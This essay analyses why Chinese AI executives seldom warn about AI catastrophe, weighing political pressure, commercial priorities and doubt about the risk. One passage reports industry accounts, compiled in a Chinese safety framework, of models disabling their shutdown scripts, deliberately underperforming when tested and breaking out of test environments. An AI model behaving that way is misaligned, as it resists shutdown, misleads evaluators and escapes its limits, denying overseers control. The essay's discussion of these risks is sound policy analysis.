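There is much less reason to think that warning about catastrophe departs from the official line, because officials give such warnings themselves. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a complaint made familiar by American chip restrictions.

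Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, believes this was the first time Xi had publicly applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI. She isn't sure that he meant what AI safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word they have used to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The ambiguity makes it harder to tell what Xi believes, but an executive looking for safe words can repeat the president's phrase without resolving it.

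China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had used similar language three years earlier. In July 2023 he warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press a stop button. His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI. MIRI chose the quotations to show that China is willing to negotiate, so they are a poor sample of Chinese opinion, but they are good evidence of what an official can say.

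The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from the standards committee TC260, drafted under the CAC's guidance. According to CNA, the first version, in September 2024, already acknowledged that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle about preventing loss of control.

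The CAC and TC260 were thus on the third version of their framework when the call for a slowdown came. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 in Jinan on 14 September, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that people should watch whether it might develop beyond their ability to foresee and control it.

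The committee also wants common rules for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks", and tells regulators to act promptly on dangers to human survival. One passage collects industry reports of models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and intruded on real systems. Within two days of Amodei's essay, TC260 had thus covered both of his reasons for slowing down. A document this long must have been in preparation well before then, so the wording is unlikely to be a reply to him.

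TC260 credits research institutes and companies in the industry with helping to write the framework. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that nobody in the industry may mention catastrophe. But the framework does not require executives to speak about it, and it describes promoting innovation as the first priority. It also lists other countries' export controls as a safety risk because they threaten the supply of chips and software.

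Chinese readers could find blunter warnings than TC260's. On 10 September, two days before the slowdown call, the website of the state newspaper Guangming Daily carried a Global Times report that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026). According to CGAIG's *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), academics at Fudan University had released a report on the risks of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect) at the Shanghai conference on the day of Xi's speech.

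Chen Deli of DeepSeek has spoken publicly about mass unemployment, which is arguably a more sensitive subject in China than extinction. He told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations, as Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) reports. He wanted AI companies to warn people which occupations would go first. Mass unemployment isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, but it directly affects social stability, which Chinese leaders care about a great deal.

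### Support for the American slowdown became costly

State media attacked Amodei's proposal almost at once. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called his essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day, a China Daily editorial called the appeal by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. According to The Straits Times, the editorial also argued that Washington was turning to software after its chip curbs had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models.

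Later that week, Global Times extended the criticism to the safety measures themselves. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the paper that stricter testing and outside audits would cost newcomers more than established companies, and so slow the leaders less than their competitors. A Chinese executive reading this might have hesitated to endorse even access for outside evaluators, the mildest part of Amodei's plan.

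It is less clear what the Foreign Ministry was objecting to. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on the 14th that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. He might have meant fear of AI or fear of China. According to Mint, he was asked whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, which suggests he was rejecting the idea of a Chinese threat. But in the headline of its Russian-language report, Xinhua said he condemned narratives about threats from artificial intelligence. A cautious executive would have had to allow for this broader meaning, because the state news agency itself had published it.

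Guo sounded quite different a day later, when Bloomberg asked him to explain himself and to say how China assessed risks such as AI-made biological weapons, according to Sina's Chinese text of the exchange. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports his reply that China had noted the American industry's remarks and that countries should quickly strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own. Guo thus accepted the danger but still rejected a remedy designed by three American companies.

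In mid-September, then, people in China could say that AI might escape human control, but the pressure gave them good reason not to say that Amodei was right about what to do.

State media had treated even the idea of slowing down as respectable seven months earlier. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts from an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, by a commentator for the Party newspaper People's Daily. Zeng thought it "better to slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to risk putting humanity in an irreversible situation. He is a scientist rather than an executive, though, and he praised China's own proposals for governing AI and asked nothing of China that he didn't also ask of other countries. State media evidently objected less to a slower pace than to a slowdown on American terms that would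 leave China behind.

A Chinese executive in the autumn of 2026 could therefore repeat Xi's phrase about loss of control at almost no risk. It would have been somewhat riskier to argue, as Zeng had, that every country should go more slowly, because the government wanted rapid development and the executive's own company was part of that effort. Endorsing Amodei's plan would have been riskier still, with Xi and Trump due to meet in Washington within two weeks.

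We can only guess at the size of that last risk. The ministry and the newspapers were criticising Americans, and we can't infer from their statements what they would have done to a Chinese founder who agreed with them. The plan's curbs on China also gave such a founder a commercial reason to stay away from it, so we can't tell whether the large developers refused to comment out of fear or self-interest.

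Political pressure would explain why an executive leaves catastrophe out of a long talk on the future of AI only if it discouraged executives from raising the subject at all. The evidence for that is weak, at least since the first framework in 2024. Executives may have had more reason to avoid the subject before then, and some may have kept the habit.

### Whether executives are hiding their worry

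The constraint explanation also requires that executives privately worry about catastrophe. Officials' behaviour, however intimidating, can't establish this, and the theory of preference falsification shows only how people could hide such a worry. Evidence would have to come from the executives or people who work with them, for example a memo to senior staff that treats catastrophe as likely while the company's public statements ignore it.

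Researchers could measure hidden worry among laboratory staff with a list experiment, a survey method that doesn't require anyone to admit to it. They would split staff at random into two groups. People in the first group read four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. People in the second group get the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI could end human control within twenty years". In an invented example, if the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.4 implies that about 40% of people agree with the fifth statement, though nobody can tell which ones. If only 15% agreed when an interviewer asked them directly, the 25-point gap would suggest that many were holding back. The method needs hundreds of respondents, so it would work for engineers but not for nine chief executives.

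Published reporting on private views is much thinner than this and gives little support to the idea of hidden worry. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), an article from the Wall Street Journal, reports that some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories consider an existential threat distant because the technology is still so immature. The engineers may have been guarded with a foreign newspaper, but they could have declined the interview if they were afraid to discuss the danger, and they chose to explain why they weren't worried. The entrepreneur's insistence on anonymity when speaking to Lin is evidence that some people in the industry find the subject sensitive, but it doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe.

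According to the Journal's article, Tang Jie of Z.ai told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He said it would also invest in what he called "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars to understand how AI makes its decisions. An executive who thought the dangers imaginary would be unlikely to promise that much, though a promise is weaker evidence of concern than actual spending.

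Tang's message could be a sign of private worry, since Z.ai declined to comment on the slowdown call two months later. But he can't have been trying very hard to hide it if he told his employees, and the message soon reached an American newspaper. It seems more likely that he was willing to discuss danger in connection with his own company's plans but not Amodei's. Either a position constraint or a dislike of commenting on competitors would explain that.

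### The words executives could safely use

The biggest problem with the constraint explanation is that Chinese executives rarely use even state-approved vocabulary. If they were worried and feared only taking the wrong position, they could quote Xi on loss of control or TC260 on models that resist shutdown, and say what their companies were doing about it. This might even benefit them, since the government has been telling developers to prepare for these problems. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to CNA.

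A defender of the explanation can reply that the permission is uncertain. Xi never explained what he meant by loss of control, and other officials have different priorities. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six principal risks from AI in a September essay, including one to the security of the political regime. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. An executive who discussed rogue AI might therefore side with the wrong official. The Foreign Ministry's change of tone between a Monday and a Tuesday would probably have added to that worry.

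Officials can also withdraw permission they have given. The framework isn't law, and TC260 rewrites it every year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents these updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence while it holds off on new binding rules. The regulator's preference for flexibility may lead companies to keep their own options open.

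This reply is reasonable for claims that are specific or new. An executive has little basis for judging whether he may say that a particular model could escape, or that the industry should stop at a certain level of ability. The reply is much less convincing for repeating the president's own words, which must be among the safest things anyone in China can say. Executives have also been given steadily more permission to discuss these risks. TC260 went further in each version of the framework, and in November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative.

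The *Qiushi* article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But defenders of the constraint explanation should say how much official permission would count against it. It is fair to give executives some time, because Xi spoke as recently as July and heads of companies don't give long interviews every month. If the state kept raising loss of control and executives still had nothing specific to say about it by the end of 2027, uncertainty about permission would be a poor explanation.

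A better reply is that official phrases are of little use to someone who is really worried. A founder who repeats that AI must stay under human control doesn't warn anyone by doing so, and what he would want to say, about his own models or the pace of the AI race, is still risky. So it isn't very surprising if a frightened executive doesn't bother with the phrases, and their absence is somewhat weaker evidence against the constraint explanation than it first seems.

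But executives do use "recursive self-improvement", one of the framework's most alarming terms, to describe what they are trying to build. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay and the day before TC260 called for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Four days later, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage plan for AI that improves itself. The plan calls for strict safeguards, including verified test environments, but also presents automated research as a competitive advantage for companies. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. A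 company afraid of the subject would hardly have advertised a self-training system to investors that weekend.

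## A business culture that puts applications first

The application-first explanation starts with the audiences that Chinese AI executives address, such as the investors to whom Z.ai announced its self-training system. Investors, customers and officials judge Chinese AI companies by how many people use their products and how much money those products bring in. The danger that worries Amodei comes from systems more capable than anything these companies now sell, so their executives have little reason to bring it up, even if nobody would punish them for doing so.

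The strong version of this explanation is that executives do not think about AGI because running a software business takes all their attention. The weak version is that they do think about it, and may want to build it, but gain nothing by discussing how it could go wrong. The strong version is easy to refute, because one chief executive who states AGI as his aim and spends money accordingly is a counterexample. The weak version is harder to test, because fear or a lack of worry would produce the same silence.

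### Low prices and little revenue at home

Liang Wenfeng told investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round that far too many Chinese companies were building large general-purpose models, according to a leaked transcript that Momentum Works (2026) translated in part. He expected three or four companies to remain in real competition and said prices were already low enough for a price war. Liang has not confirmed the transcript. In August 2026, Semafor also described a price war, which it said threatened Alibaba's and Tencent's margins as they tried to earn profits by bundling their models into workplace tools.

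Competition for ordinary users has been just as expensive. On the eve of the 2026 Lunar New Year, ByteDance offered users of its Doubao chatbot a prize pool of 100,000 gifts, including humanoid robots and electric cars, according to The Information. Alibaba gave each user of its Qwen chatbot a 25-yuan shopping voucher, and Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan for cash gifts.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, says that text chatbots and general assistants earn almost nothing inside China, though customers there do pay for video generation. At the January summit in Beijing, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that most people in China use a chatbot as an enhanced search engine. He called selling to Chinese businesses "truly difficult" and said that companies making coding agents have to break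 into foreign markets, ChinaTalk reports. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025, 70% of it from overseas, and an adjusted net loss of $250 million, Fortune reports.

A company in this position needs users, paying customers and lower costs, and a speech about catastrophe wouldn't bring it any of these. It would probably also struggle to sell safety as a feature, because customers who won't pay much for a better model are unlikely to pay for a safer one, at least when the dangers are ones they haven't yet experienced.

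Computing power is also scarce. Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, said at the same summit that American computing power might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times, and that much of it went into research on the next generation of models. At Alibaba, serving existing customers used up "the vast majority of our compute". Safety tests need the same chips, so the shortage is a good explanation for why a company runs few of them. Executives can talk about catastrophe without using any computing power, so the shortage can explain their silence only indirectly, because teams that lack the computing power to study future systems make fewer alarming discoveries for their chief executive to talk about.

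### Investors and officials reward adoption

Z.ai and MiniMax went public early partly because they had few other ways to raise money. According to Egypt Independent, American start-ups can raise several rounds of venture capital, whereas Chinese ones have fewer investors to turn to and face more pressure to show quickly that the business works. By April 2026 Z.ai's shares had risen more than 570% from their listing price and MiniMax's more than 470%, and both sometimes moved by double-digit percentages in a day. Business Standard's *China defies global 'AI scare trade' as investors chase winners* reports that Morgan Stanley forecast MiniMax's revenue could reach about $700 million by 2027, up to ten times its 2025 level. When a company's share price depends this heavily on revenue it has yet to earn, its chief executive has a strong reason not to say that the next model may be too dangerous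 to release.

Although investors have pushed these companies towards applications, some are evidently also making a long-term bet on better models. Z.ai's losses grew, mostly because it spent 45% more on research and development, but investors still bid up its shares.

The state's main plan for AI also rewards use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for putting AI into science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A company can help meet these targets by selling an assistant to factories or hospitals, but building the world's most capable model or proving it safe would not count towards them.

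Executives have helped present China's "AI+" policy abroad. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, and the head of Tencent's cloud business, Dawson Tong, sat on a panel about it at the World Economic Forum, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

Local officials have similar priorities. Their superiors assess them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability, Graylin and colleagues report. Officials give start-ups office space, some computing power, and access to city and provincial leaders, which is often the most valuable of the three. A founder who wants that access has reason to talk about jobs and new products. He might also avoid frightening anyone, but this pressure is much milder than a threat from the state.

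### What a visitor heard in Shanghai

The best direct evidence for the application-first explanation comes from Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, who talked to people from laboratories and others close to the regulators around the July conference. He reports that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", not as a conscious or godlike system, and regard it as one long-term goal among several.

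He also found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a subject for research. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

If AGI means a very capable worker, an executive will mostly ask what it costs and whether it makes mistakes. Named speakers have described AGI similarly. Tang Jie of Z.ai said in January that AI will have taken up an occupation once it can complete long tasks, and in the leaked transcript Liang describes robots as a way to meet people's need for labour.

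Treating safety as compliance would also help explain why official warnings have had little effect on what executives say. According to Graylin's contacts, regulators use "safety" to mean security and control of information, which in practice means keeping a model's output within the state's content rules. TC260's framework goes further but isn't binding. A company that did only what regulators enforced would therefore spend its safety budget mainly on censorship, and its chief executive could sincerely say he took safety seriously without having considered catastrophe.

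Graylin's account rests on conversations with people he doesn't name. He doesn't report how many laboratories he asked or how senior his contacts were, so nobody can check whether the head of any particular company shares these views. Several contacts argued that American chip restrictions harm safety by leaving laboratories with less computing power for testing, an argument that serves companies that want the restrictions lifted. But I find his account of laboratories regarding safety as a chore fairly credible, because people trying to impress an American visitor would be unlikely to say so.

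Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference for the same centre, came away more hopeful. He believed Chinese thinking on safety had changed a great deal in a year, and he described the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as treating safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. Both men could be right, because Triolo's strongest examples are research institutes and Graylin was describing commercial laboratories.

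Business people who spoke to CNBC after the slowdown call described a similar focus. Alex Lu, the founder of LSY Consulting, said that Chinese companies were trying to put AI's potential to use rather than looking for the most impressive models, wallstreet-online reports. The main difficulty he mentioned was hallucination, the tendency of models to produce made-up answers. Ray Von of OpenPie said that businesses had seen productivity gains but no immediate profit or cost savings. He thought the public discussion of ever more powerful models distracted from this.

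Lu and Von work with businesses that use AI, and neither runs a laboratory that trains leading models. The same is true of Chi Zhang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's business with the finance industry. Zhang told a conference in Shenzhen that China's biggest advantages lay in applications (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). All three are good sources on what Chinese customers want, but much weaker ones on what Liang Wenfeng or Tang Jie thinks about.

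### The companies that say they want AGI

The founders of the leading start-ups often talk about AGI. In a 2024 interview quoted by High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese AI, Liang said, "Our destination is AGI." The newsletter also quotes Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, as saying that the company "wasn't founded simply as a company to make money" and that its original goal was to explore what AGI ultimately is. Yang Zhilin said he named Moonshot for that ambition.

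Yang is the most explicit about wanting both research and revenue. He told Overseas Unicorn in 2024 that he hoped to combine OpenAI's "technology idealism" with ByteDance's business philosophy, according to ChinaTalk. He argued that a company that ignores commercial value will find it very hard to make a great product.

The large companies also have ambitions beyond practical applications. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He was speaking to people who might rent the computing power for that work, so the speech was also a sales pitch.

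DeepSeek is the strongest counterexample to the view that Chinese companies care only about applications. Liang told prospective investors in May 2026 that he would put AGI ahead of short-term commercialisation, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. The leaked record of his four-hour meeting with investors suggests that he meant it. He said that in the previous year DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

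In that meeting, Liang said DeepSeek builds each model primarily for its own use, so that it can develop the next one faster. "We are now quite certain that we need AI to help us build AGI," he said, in Momentum Works' translation. He expected AI to go beyond what humans know, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it played a move no human had ever seen. He also thought progress might become non-linear once AI was speeding up its own research.

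This is recursive self-improvement, and Liang described it to investors as a business plan. The strong version of the explanation is therefore false for DeepSeek and very hard to defend for Z.ai and Moonshot. It may be true of some managers at Tencent or Baidu, whose other businesses keep them busy, but executives at the companies most comparable to Anthropic and OpenAI clearly think about AGI.

### Why the ambition did not bring warnings

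Liang's meeting is also the closest thing on record to a test of how a Chinese founder talks about AGI in private. ChinaTalk reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. None of the 13 investor questions that Momentum Works published mentions them, though the firm chose which questions to publish and left out some sensitive passages.

If the strong version were right, Liang would have talked mainly about customers, but he didn't. If he were privately frightened of AI catastrophe and afraid of the state, he might have said more behind closed doors than he does in public, and he didn't. The second inference is weaker, because he was asking for money and may have guessed that someone would leak the meeting. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told prospective investors in July that it was suspending its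 next funding round, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition with America went viral.

Chinese executives often discuss AGI with potential investors, who are attracted by the prospect of AGI but may hesitate if they hear about its dangers. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* describes one such conversation, in which Z.ai's Zhang Peng discussed the path to AGI and his company's business model with the founder of Xueqiu, an investment site. An executive who wanted to warn people about AGI would probably choose a different occasion.

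People at Chinese AI companies do sometimes use public events to raise a danger they take seriously, even when it doesn't help sales. Chen Deli's warning at Wuzhen about unemployment, for example, had no obvious commercial benefit. He gave it while sharing a stage with the founders of other well-known Hangzhou start-ups, and in the same session AGI was described as DeepSeek's fundamental goal, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

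DeepSeek's finances are a bigger problem for the weak version. According to The Information (2026), the company ran entirely on Liang's personal wealth until the spring of 2026. Even then, he supplied 40% of its first funding round himself. If commercial pressure were the main reason for silence about catastrophe, we would expect Liang to talk about it more freely than the other founders, and MiniMax and Z.ai to have become noticeably quieter after their listings. I know of no evidence that either happened. Liang seldom speaks in public about anything, so his silence is weaker evidence than a more talkative founder's would be, but it still counts against the theory.

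Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with the weak version. At the January summit the moderator, Li Guangmi, called Anthropic a great source of inspiration for China because it had concentrated on business customers, coding and agents. Amodei thus runs the sort of company that Chinese founders want to copy, yet he warns about catastrophe more than almost anyone. A defender of the weak version can reply that American companies have richer customers and more patient investors, so warnings hurt their business less. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how much warnings hurt a business, which nobody has measured in either country.

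Commercial pressure probably explains part of the pattern. It can explain why executives leave danger out of talks to investors and customers, and why they usually mean reliability when they do mention risk. If this explanation is right, executives should start discussing loss of control once the risk costs them sales, for instance if foreign companies refuse to buy agents without proof that they stay within their instructions. MiniMax should be among the first, because most of its customers are abroad.

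But having nothing to gain is enough to keep an executive silent only if the executive isn't very worried. People who expect a disaster often warn others even when doing so hurts their own interests, and a founder who really thought his research might end human control would have reasons to speak besides revenue. The weak version therefore needs a further claim about what these executives believe. Yang Zhilin gave some indication of his own beliefs in January, when he quoted a conversation with his company's model, Kimi. ChinaTalk summarised the point of the conversation as being that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

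## Doubt that AI catastrophe is likely or near

An executive who thinks a catastrophe unlikely or remote has no warning to give, whatever the state or his investors want from him. Such doubt could explain why founders who talk so much about building AGI don't warn people about it. But at least four different beliefs can produce low concern, and a person can hold any one of them without the others:

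- AGI is far off, and so are its dangers.
- AGI may come soon, but engineers will be able to keep it under control.
- A model might go rogue, but the Chinese state could shut it down.
- The American warnings are marketing, or a means of holding China back.

Different evidence would change each belief. Someone who thinks AGI is far off should start to worry if models improve much faster than expected. Someone who trusts engineers or the state needn't worry about faster progress, but might worry after an incident that people struggled to stop. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing might reconsider if American companies gave up something valuable because of the danger.

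### AGI as a distant prospect

Some Chinese researchers expect AGI to arrive slowly. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), writes that they tend to imagine it emerging through robots and feedback from the physical world, whereas Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence in software. The Chinese picture would be less frightening because robots have to be built and learn from real objects in real time, so people would probably have years to notice a problem. Qian suspects that each country imagines the kind of AGI it is equipped to build, since China has a deep supply chain for robots but fewer advanced chips.

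Other Chinese experts doubt that today's models are as good as their promoters claim. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects many such remarks. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, thought large models were overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance".

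Baidu's Robin Li is the only head of a major AI developer in Fu's collection. In 2023 he called the repeated development of foundation models "a tremendous waste of social resources", but he was complaining about duplication, and a person who thinks China has too many large models can still expect one of them to become dangerous. Most of Fu's other sceptics were also worried about wasted money, overcapacity or jobs, so we can infer little about their views on catastrophe, except that someone who finds a model barely useful in a factory is unlikely to fear that it will take over.

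The belief that AGI is distant doesn't fit the founders of the leading start-ups very well. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that AI would help build AGI, and Z.ai is raising money for a self-training system. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier for thinking so. The belief probably explains the calm of some engineers and managers better than Liang's.

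### Trust in engineers and in the state

Chorzempa gave another reason for calm. He said Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, believe the Americans are dealing with the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), and expect to use that work. An executive who thinks this way could accept that the danger is real and still not worry much about it, but he would be relying on competitors to solve the problem and publish the solution before his own models needed it.

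Others trust the state to deal with a rogue system. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays a New York Times report of September 2026, reports that many people in China find the American warnings hard to imagine because the Communist Party controls technology so tightly. During the pandemic, the government locked down entire cities and tracked millions of people. If an AI went rogue, they reason, the authorities could shut it down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible. This is the journalists' description of a widespread attitude, and NDTV doesn't quote an executive who holds it.

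A blackout might well stop a system running in a Chinese data centre, but it wouldn't stop copies elsewhere, and open-weight models such as DeepSeek's run on machines all over the world. It also wouldn't stop a pathogen that someone had made with a model's help. The pandemic is a weak precedent for confidence in the state, because the lockdowns began after the virus had spread. Such confidence is therefore a better reason for Chinese executives to be calm about small incidents than about catastrophic ones, though they may not have thought about the difference.

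### Warnings as marketing

The doubts that Chinese business people voiced in September 2026 were mostly about the Americans' motives. The consultant Alex Lu told CNBC that Anthropic's statements were marketing, according to wallstreet-online. Ray Von of OpenPie said that people in China paid them little attention because American executives had said such things before. Renjie Guo, who founded and runs another Chinese AI company, said the Americans issued warnings once Chinese companies had built superior AI, and he didn't believe the timing was a coincidence, Dagens PS reports.

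Von's complaint rather undermines Guo's, because if American executives have been giving these warnings for years, Chinese success can't have started them. Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models in March 2023, almost two years before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition famous. Guo could reply that the warnings have become louder as the competition has grown, which is true, but AI has also become more capable over the same period, so the timing fits either explanation.

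Chinese media made the same accusation in more detail. NDTV reports that they called the warnings "fear marketing" by American firms that wanted to keep their lead. Global Times pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Another Global Times article listed Anthropic's political interests, including a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and a $40 million donation to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and tighter controls on chips. According to Haber.ba's *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the technology research firm Omdia, thinks the Chinese government also sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American advantage.

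Anthropic would probably benefit from some of what Amodei proposes, but his warning could still be true. None of these facts affects whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

The marketing theory can explain why American warnings haven't alarmed Chinese executives, but not why they weren't already alarmed. Someone who believes that Amodei would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real has no reason to change their mind on hearing it, whatever they thought before.

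Chinese developers have more specific reasons to discount what Anthropic says. In February 2026, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, NDTV Profit reports. People at those companies may distrust Amodei on any subject.

Evidence of real sacrifice could weaken the theory that these warnings are made for publicity. Sam Altman said in his November essay that slowing OpenAI's internal development had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal. If outsiders could confirm this, it would be fairly good evidence that he meant the warning, since he could have got the publicity from the essay without slowing development.

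### What entrepreneurs have said in private

WIRED reported that some entrepreneurs at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai said privately that existential risk mattered less to them than scaling up and beating their rivals.

That shows that such people exist and that at least some of them gave the same unworried answer offstage, but it doesn't show how common they are. Even if 45% of all Chinese executives were worried, a reporter who picked five at random would have about a one in twenty chance of finding none who were worried (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Reporters also don't pick at random. They talk to whoever is willing, and a frightened executive may be less willing than a relaxed one.

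The entrepreneurs were also ranking their priorities, not estimating the probability of catastrophe. A founder who thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe might still worry more about competitors, because they could put him out of business this year. The entrepreneurs spoke a year before the attack on Hugging Face and before Xi talked about loss of control, so some may have changed their minds.

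Still, Liang revealed no hidden fear when he met investors, and neither did the engineers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If many executives were secretly frightened, we would expect at least one such conversation to have revealed it. But none of the listeners was a close colleague, and people may well be franker with close colleagues.

### The Hong Kong forum

At the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, two scientists made the fullest public case against the slowdown call. They were Gao Wen, the laboratory director who put development first, and Gong Ke, who leads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. The Free Press Journal reports that Gong said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people have built, not an uncontrollable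 natural force, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation.

Neither Gong nor Gao seems to have thought the danger was distant. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Gong wanted governments to require companies to report AI incidents, and Gao was also open to some limits. Both evidently believe that people can keep AI under control with the right precautions.

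Gong's comparison with aviation is only partly reassuring. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers corrected the next aircraft. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that they would get a second attempt. Aviation regulators also keep new aircraft on the ground until the makers have shown that the aircraft are safe, which is similar to what Amodei is asking for.

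Both men agreed with the government about the slowdown, and both hold posts close to it. Gong followed the official line closely in a July interview with the state-run Global Times (Lin and Chen, *From digital to embodied intelligence*), where he quoted the four questions from Xi's conference speech and then went through Xi's four principles. An adviser in his position would have found it very awkward to side with Amodei in December, so his rejection of a slowdown is weak evidence of what he believes.

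His other remarks are more informative, because he did not have to compare AI with aircraft or ask for mandatory incident reports. A man merely avoiding trouble could have said much less. On the same stage, Xue Lan, the moderator, was able to voice his worry about the leading developers. The official outlets Xinhua and People's Daily did not mention the slowdown in their reports on the forum, though they might have if the authorities had wanted a public rebuttal.

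Advisers may also agree with the official line for reasons other than fear, because governments appoint advisers whose views they like and advisers help shape policy. Gong and Gao may well believe what they said. But they are only two scientists, both with government roles, and it would be rash to infer Yang Zhilin's or Tang Jie's views from theirs.

### What surveys can add

Surveys find widespread optimism about AI among the Chinese public. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. She also cites a 2025 report by the University of Queensland and KPMG Australia, in which 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to trust what AI systems produce, compared with 52% of Americans.

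Neither question is about catastrophe, and someone can expect AI to do more good than harm while still thinking there is a small chance that it ends in disaster. Qian also doubts that the optimism means people are unafraid, though the fear she describes is about losing work. More than 24 million workers in China had lost their state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. She argues that such upheavals taught people which responses to disruption were permissible, so fear and optimism can look the same from the outside.

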